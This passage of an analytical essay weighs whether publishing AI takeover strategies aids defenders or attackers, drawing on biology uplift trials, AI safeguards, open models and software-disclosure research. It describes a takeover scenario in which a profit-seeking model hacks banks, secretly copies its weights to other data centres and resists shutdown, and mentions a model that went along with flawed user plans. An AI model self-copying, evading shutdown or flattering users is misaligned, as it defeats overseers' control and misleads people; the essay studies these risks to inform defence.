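| Refuses to plan but helps with the steps | 20 | 300 | 1% | 2.8 |

Publishing does by far the most harm in the last row. The AI that plans for anybody is still more dangerous overall, because about 2.5 people would succeed with its help even if nobody published anything.

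The author's silence and the AI's refusal therefore depend on each other to limit how many people have the strategy. If the author keeps quiet and the AI refuses to plan, 20 people have it, compared with 250 if only the author keeps quiet and 300 if only the AI refuses. An author has little reason to hold back if they expect AI systems to answer such questions, and a developer has little reason to make its AI refuse if it expects the plan to be online.

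An AI that is willing to plan but can't think of a particular strategy leaves the person in the same position as one that refuses. This is the same window as before, with a person's motive added.

A text also has an advantage over even a willing AI because people can read it in private. Companies that run AI systems on their own computers can see what users ask, and some look for signs of misuse. A person who asks such a system how to overthrow a government may attract attention that a reader of a public report would not.

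### What AI added for beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on how much AI adds to what people can already find comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone had internet access. Half were blocked from using AI tools, while the other half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off.

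Participants received the goal of each task but no instructions. The trial therefore measured how much AI helped them work out and perform the steps, and couldn't show whether AI gives people ideas they would not have had.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. A later statistical model pooling all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could range from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish.

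The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

If an AI multiplied each amateur's chance of success by 1.4 instead of 10, the 2.8 in the last row of the table would fall to 0.39. That is slightly above the 0.28 without AI, so publishing would be hardly more dangerous than before.

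But the small effect may have had a lot to do with bad advice, which newer models are less likely to give. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. They report that the original analysis had counted only four people in the AI group as choosing the wrong DNA fragments for one task. But many people had asked for several fragments, and 27 of the 60 who requested materials went on to use a wrong combination. Four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

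That figure may overstate how well the rest of the group would have done, since the people who chose correctly were probably also better at lab work. Still, choosing fragments is done on a computer and doesn't take manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They expect a new trial could find a larger effect.

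According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, this trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Such trials take so long that the models in them are out of date by the time the results appear.

### When the work is on a screen

AI helped beginners much more with tasks they could do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared people with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed many hours of work. Average accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. (They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times.)

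AI improved scores on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology problem for which the researchers gave participants the key published paper. People without AI scored 0.582 and people with AI scored 0.534, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed the hardest part, which was finding the right method in the literature.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing a text with an AI, and it supports the idea that one can stand in for the other. But it covers only one problem with about 15 participants, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the problem's instructions. Some models also refused to help, so AI might have helped more if none had refused.

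AI systems working alone often scored higher than people using them. Beginners evidently don't always recognise a good answer, so a person with an AI may be a worse strategist than the AI by itself. This is mildly reassuring for now, but less so once an AI can do a whole job and the user only has to tell it to start.

### Anthropic's statement of June 2026

A year after the laboratory trial, Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about a much stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. It gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of vetted partners and released a version with extra safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to the *System Card* (2026) for both models, Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" who want chemical or biological weapons.

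The company nonetheless judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new kinds of weapons, which a model meets if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

Its strongest evidence of danger came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each working with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three expert teams. Graders estimated the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The exercise had only six teams and no group without AI, and nobody tested the plans in a field.

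The weaknesses Anthropic lists matter even more for the "devise it anyway" argument. Mythos 5 reliably combined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced an approach that reviewers thought was really new. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan a catastrophic attack. All five chose the same broad type of weapon, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

In mid-2026 a leading model was much better at helping with known approaches than at inventing new ones, at least in biology. If the same is true of strategy, a person with such a model would get a competent version of what is already public, and the choice to publish or withhold an unusual idea would still matter for the same reason as before. Mythos 5 also tended to go along with the user's plan, sometimes even after noticing a flaw in it, so someone who brought it a published strategy would probably get diligent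 help, whether the strategy was good or bad.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The laboratory trial gave beginners the leading models of mid-2025, about a year older than Mythos 5, and measured completed lab work. Anthropic's exercises mostly used scientists and judged written plans. Anthropic also found that people with more expertise got more out of the model. So AI may currently help most the groups that have money and some skill but lack a particular specialist, such as al-Qaeda, which had a good microbiologist but nobody who had worked with anthrax.

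All this evidence concerns biology, and there is no comparable trial available of whether AI helps people seize power. We can't simply apply the biology numbers to that question. Propaganda, surveillance and hacking happen largely on computers, where AI already helps beginners a lot, but winning over a general depends on trust and position, and laboratory studies and multiple-choice tests are poor guides to those. Researchers could at least run a tabletop exercise in which some teams have an AI, some have a published scenario, some have both and some have neither. That would show whether the scenario and the AI replace each other or work better together.

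### Who still meets a refusal

The human exception still partly holds because of refusals and limits on access. If the best models won't plan an attack for ordinary users, those users have only their own ideas and whatever they can read, so withholding a text from them can make a real difference.

Safeguards have varied in how well they work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting sensitive information from mid-2025 models despite their safeguards. That figure comes from what participants wrote about their work, so it doesn't measure how often the models refused.

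Anthropic has since added stricter controls. In Fable 5, separate classifiers look for requests about certain subjects, and in Anthropic's own apps a weaker model answers them instead. Approved researchers can apply for fuller access. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version of the pair, released in September, the public model still can't do certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

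The new classifiers in Fable 5 cover biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, copying the model's abilities and developing leading AI systems. They don't cover plans for seizing power, though the model's ordinary training may still lead it to refuse some requests for them. Deciding which requests to block would be hard in any case, because historians, novelists, soldiers and people who write coup scenarios all have good reasons to ask how governments fall. Refusing to discuss the subject at all would mostly inconvenience these people.

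Refusals also stop amateurs more reliably than powerful people and states. Anthropic thinks a determined, sophisticated and well-funded state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. Heads of AI companies could get a plan without theft, because developers keep versions of their models that refuse very little for tests like the ones above, and an executive who controlled such a version could ask it. The human exception therefore disappears first for some of the people in Forethought's coup scenarios and lasts longest for amateurs with ordinary accounts.

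### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download and run. After that, they can't withdraw a model, see what people ask it or enforce its safeguards. These open models generally trail the leading ones by some months, so refusals by the leading models only delay people's access to a strategy. If the gap were eight months, the public could get a strategy from an open model about eight months after the first leading model became able to devise it.

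Nielsen (2023) makes a broader version of this point in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. He argues that safeguards would have to hold on every powerful system anyone ever builds, and that even a perfectly safe first system would spread ideas that others could use to build less careful ones. He worries that there may be easy recipes for mass destruction that humanity has so far been too stupid to find, and that a superintelligence could find them for anyone who asked. Authors could not prevent this by withholding what they know, because they would not know these recipes.

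Open models can share in the benefits of openness, and Nielsen grants that they may spread power more fairly in the short term. He objects that in the long term too much power will be available to people, and that wider access makes this worse.

The delay ends sooner for some strategies than for others. An open model can probably already list the obvious ways to seize power, so withholding them from someone who has such a model achieves almost nothing. Until open models can invent an unusual strategy, publishing it would give their users something the models couldn't. Developers can lengthen that period by filtering dangerous subjects out of open models' training data, but as with the filtered biology models, this protects less if a web search can supply the missing information.

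## Do defenders gain more from publication than a misaligned AI does?

Even if the "devise it anyway" argument is sound, it shows only that publishing a takeover strategy does no harm. An author still needs a reason to publish, usually that readers can prepare for the strategy. If the argument is only partly sound, publishing does some harm, which the author has to weigh against what defenders gain.

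### Who can use the knowledge

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way of doing this for research that somebody might misuse. Their framework comes down to five questions:

1. Would attackers have the knowledge even if nobody published it? Shevlane and Dafoe call this *counterfactual possession*.
2. Can attackers understand the knowledge and apply it?
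3. How many more people will look for a defence once they know about the problem?
4. Does a defence exist that works?
5. How hard is it to get that defence to everyone who needs it?

The "devise it anyway" argument is that any AI able to apply a takeover strategy would already have it, even without a given publication. An attacker can have a strategy without devising it, since it can also get the knowledge from somebody else's text. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the window in which attackers can apply a discovery but could not have made it.

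An AI capable of devising a takeover strategy itself gains no plan from reading a published version, but human readers can still learn just as much from it. For example, a published scenario can teach a data centre's security manager that a model might copy itself there, if the manager has never considered it. This is probably the best general reason to publish takeover strategies.

But defenders may also be able to get these ideas without publication. If a company can ask a capable and trustworthy AI how another AI might escape, it has less need for human essays on the subject. The company still has to think to ask, and to believe the answer. Most legislators and bank regulators will probably do neither for some time, so a published text may keep helping them after it stops helping AI companies.

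### What happens after someone publishes a software flaw

The best measurements of how attackers and defenders respond to the same published information come from software security. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) modelled attackers as weighing the cost of an attack against its expected gains. In a simplified version of their model, the number of successful attacks is proportional to the share of attackers who know about a flaw multiplied by the share of vulnerable computers that remain unpatched.

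Suppose that publishing a vulnerability raises the share of attackers who know about it from 10% to 50%. Successful attacks then fall only if more than 80% of the vulnerable computers get the fix. If every attacker already knew, publication would reduce successful attacks as long as any of the computers got the fix. An AI that would have devised the strategy anyway is like an attacker who already knew, and an AI in the window is like an attacker who learns from publication.

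Arora and colleagues then studied real attacks using records from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic to them is suspicious. The records covered nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and the researchers matched the traffic to 328 known flaws. Attacks on a secret flaw slowly increased until somebody published it, and then fell rapidly. When a software maker released a fix for a flaw that nobody had published, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. They probably jumped because attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was, while many users take weeks to install it. These data are very old, and honeypots can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

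Other evidence makes publication look worse. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, cite a study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers had secretly used for an average of 312 days. Once the flaws became public, attacks on them increased by up to 100,000 times. We should expect roughly this when most attackers can use a flaw but could not have found it themselves.

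The most recent evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws. Attackers didn't have it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these firms with Chinese technology firms, which can't use Anthropic's models. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they published, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

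Attackers could read all of these publications. Yet compared with a second group of large firms outside China, the number of flaws they exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Public exploit code, or working demonstrations of how to use a flaw, increased roughly in line with the number of flaws. So attackers had the means to exploit more flaws but apparently didn't. Mosk suggests they have limited capacity and choose only the most rewarding flaws.

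This counts only modestly in favour of publishing. There were too few attacks to rule out a moderate rise or fall. The number of flaws that attackers were exploiting before they became public did not drop either, so the firms had repaired a lot of software without yet visibly preventing attacks. Mosk thinks any reduction in attacks would take time to appear, and he can't see whether users installed the fixes.

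Software firms also usually publish a flaw together with its fix. A researcher who finds a flaw commonly tells the firm privately and gives it a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix. People who publish takeover strategies seldom have a fix to publish with them, so flaws that became public before their fixes are a closer comparison. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 365 exploited flaws whose recorded fix came after publication, with a median delay of 13 days. But they could date a fix for only 16% of the exploited flaws they examined, and most of those dates came from Red Hat and Microsoft, so the typical delay may be quite different.

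### Weaknesses that nobody can patch quickly

Shevlane and Dafoe warn that people in AI have borrowed too much from software security. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, but they don't think we can assume the same of AI research, partly because weaknesses in society are harder to fix than weaknesses in software. For example, a company can send a software fix to a million computers overnight, but it has no similar way to stop a million people from trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

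Defenders can quickly fix some of the weaknesses that takeover strategies exploit, but not others. If a strategy depends on an AI getting administrator passwords, a company can change who has them the same day. If it depends on rival governments refusing to share information in a crisis, readers may understand the problem and still be unable to do anything about it.

The US law on counting presidential electoral votes shows how long a known weakness can last. Congress passed it in 1887, and legal scholars criticised its ambiguous wording for decades. In January 2021 allies of Donald Trump argued that the vice-president could reject electoral votes or delay the count, and Congress rewrote the law in December 2022. The scholars' published warnings helped by giving reformers a clear account of what to change, but Congress acted only after somebody had tried to use the weakness, and it would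 be too late to make repairs after an irreversible takeover.

Software also has the advantage that many people earn money by looking for its flaws. In Mosk's study, outside researchers who had worked only on the code of firms with access to Mythos later reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. Part of the fall may have continued an earlier drift. Still, these researchers evidently go where they can be useful, and firms pay them for each flaw. Nobody pays a bounty for finding a weakness in how a parliament supervises its army. Publishing a strategy can bring in a few more researchers, but it can't create that sort of market.

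Publicity may be more useful as a way to pressure defenders to act. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that concluded software makers release fixes sooner when somebody discloses a flaw early. A government that has ignored a private memo might respond to a newspaper article. But a software maker knows that attackers also read the disclosure, and a government that thinks AI takeover is far-fetched won't feel the same urgency.

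### What one author learned from writing a scenario

The human-level takeover story mentioned earlier, *AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs*, gives an example of what defenders can learn. Its model, trained to run a business for profit, turns to hacking banks, then breaks into a data centre in Montana and starts a copy of itself there. When its developers find out, they have the power to the first data centre turned off within a couple of hours. They need eight more hours to persuade officials to shut down the Montana one, and investigators later find more copies in China, Iran and Europe.

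The writer came to think that nearly any takeover by a human-level AI would require it to copy its weights (its numerical settings) in this way. In the story, the developers could have stopped the takeover with a power switch if the first copy had failed. The writer therefore thought that securing the weights against the model itself could be an extremely promising defence, if it was feasible. This lesson doesn't depend on the details of the plot, because making the weights very hard to copy would protect a company against many plans, including ones that nobody has written down.

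But the writer learned this by writing the story, before publishing it, and could have sent the conclusion to a few AI companies without the plot. The extra benefit of publishing is what other people learned, and there is little evidence of that. The writer shared the story because several people had found a draft useful. The writer had written other stories, but thought that readers get most of the benefit from the first scenario they read, and might not release the rest. If that is right, defenders gain less from each new scenario, even when it contains an idea that would help an AI.

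Publication also let other people check the lesson. One reader replied that copying the weights might no longer be necessary, because an AI agent could run on an ordinary server and query models that companies offer over the internet. A company that guarded only its weights would miss this route. Another reader doubted the premise, arguing that people would watch a model closely when they first let it run a real business. A third defended stories about hostile AIs because they help people adjust their controls. A closed group could have made the same points, but only if it included the right people.

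### How large the gain has to be

Multiplying the invented chances used earlier (15% for the window, 10% for an attempt and 20% for success) gives a risk from publishing of 0.3 percentage points. To offset this, defenders who read the strategy have to reduce the risk of takeover by at least 0.3 points.

Defenders can offset the added risk by making the strategy less likely to work for AIs that would have devised it anyway. In 85% of cases the AI has the strategy even without publication, which gives a risk of 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 1.7 percentage points. Publishing raises the total to 2.0 points. To bring it back to 1.7, defenders have to reduce the AI's chance of success from 20% to 17%, a relative cut of 15%.

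This necessarily matches the 15% chance of being in the window. Let *w* be the chance of being in the window, *a* the chance of an attempt, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the proportion by which defenders cut *s*. The risk is (1 − *w*)*as* if nobody publishes and (1 − *d*)*as* if somebody does, so publishing reduces the risk when *d* is larger than *w*.

This assumes that an AI past the window would use the published strategy as readily as one inside it. A much smarter AI would probably use a different strategy, so defending against the published one would do less good. If only a third of the attempts by AIs past the window used the published strategy, the total risk from it after publication would be about 0.87 points, and defenders would have to cut that by 35% to remove the 0.3 points that publication added.

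| Chance the first dangerous system is in the window | Risk added by publishing | Cut in success needed if stronger AIs would use the strategy | Cut needed if a third of their attempts would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.3 points | 15% | 35% |
| 5% | 0.1 points | 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 0.02 points | 1% | 3% |

Publication therefore gives defenders less of an advantage over a very strong AI than it first seemed, because such an AI may never use the published plan they learned to stop. Defenders gain most from learning about a step that nearly every plan needs. The scenario's writer thought copying the weights was such a step.

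The defence also has to be adopted before the first dangerous system exists. Suppose there is a 30% chance of that, and the defence would halve the chance of success. The expected cut is 15%, just enough to break even in the first row if stronger AIs would use the strategy. If the defence needs new laws in several countries, the chance of adopting it in time might be 5%. The expected cut would then be 2.5%, and publishing would do more harm than good unless the chance of being in the window is below 2.5%.

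Drawing the AI's attention to a strategy can also reverse who gains more from publication. With a window of 1%, defenders need to cut success by only 1%. If reading the strategy also raises the chance of an attempt from 10% to 10.5%, as supposed earlier, they need to cut success by about 6%. That is still a small cut for a company that can change its own security, but it may be too large where nobody has the authority to act.

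An author can often choose something between publishing and staying silent. If a handful of AI companies can fix the weakness, the author can tell them privately, as software security researchers do, and get most of the benefit with much less risk. This works less well when the fix needs voters, legislators or several governments, because too many people have to know. Those weaknesses also take the longest to fix, so the case for publishing is strongest where the defence is least likely to be ready in time.
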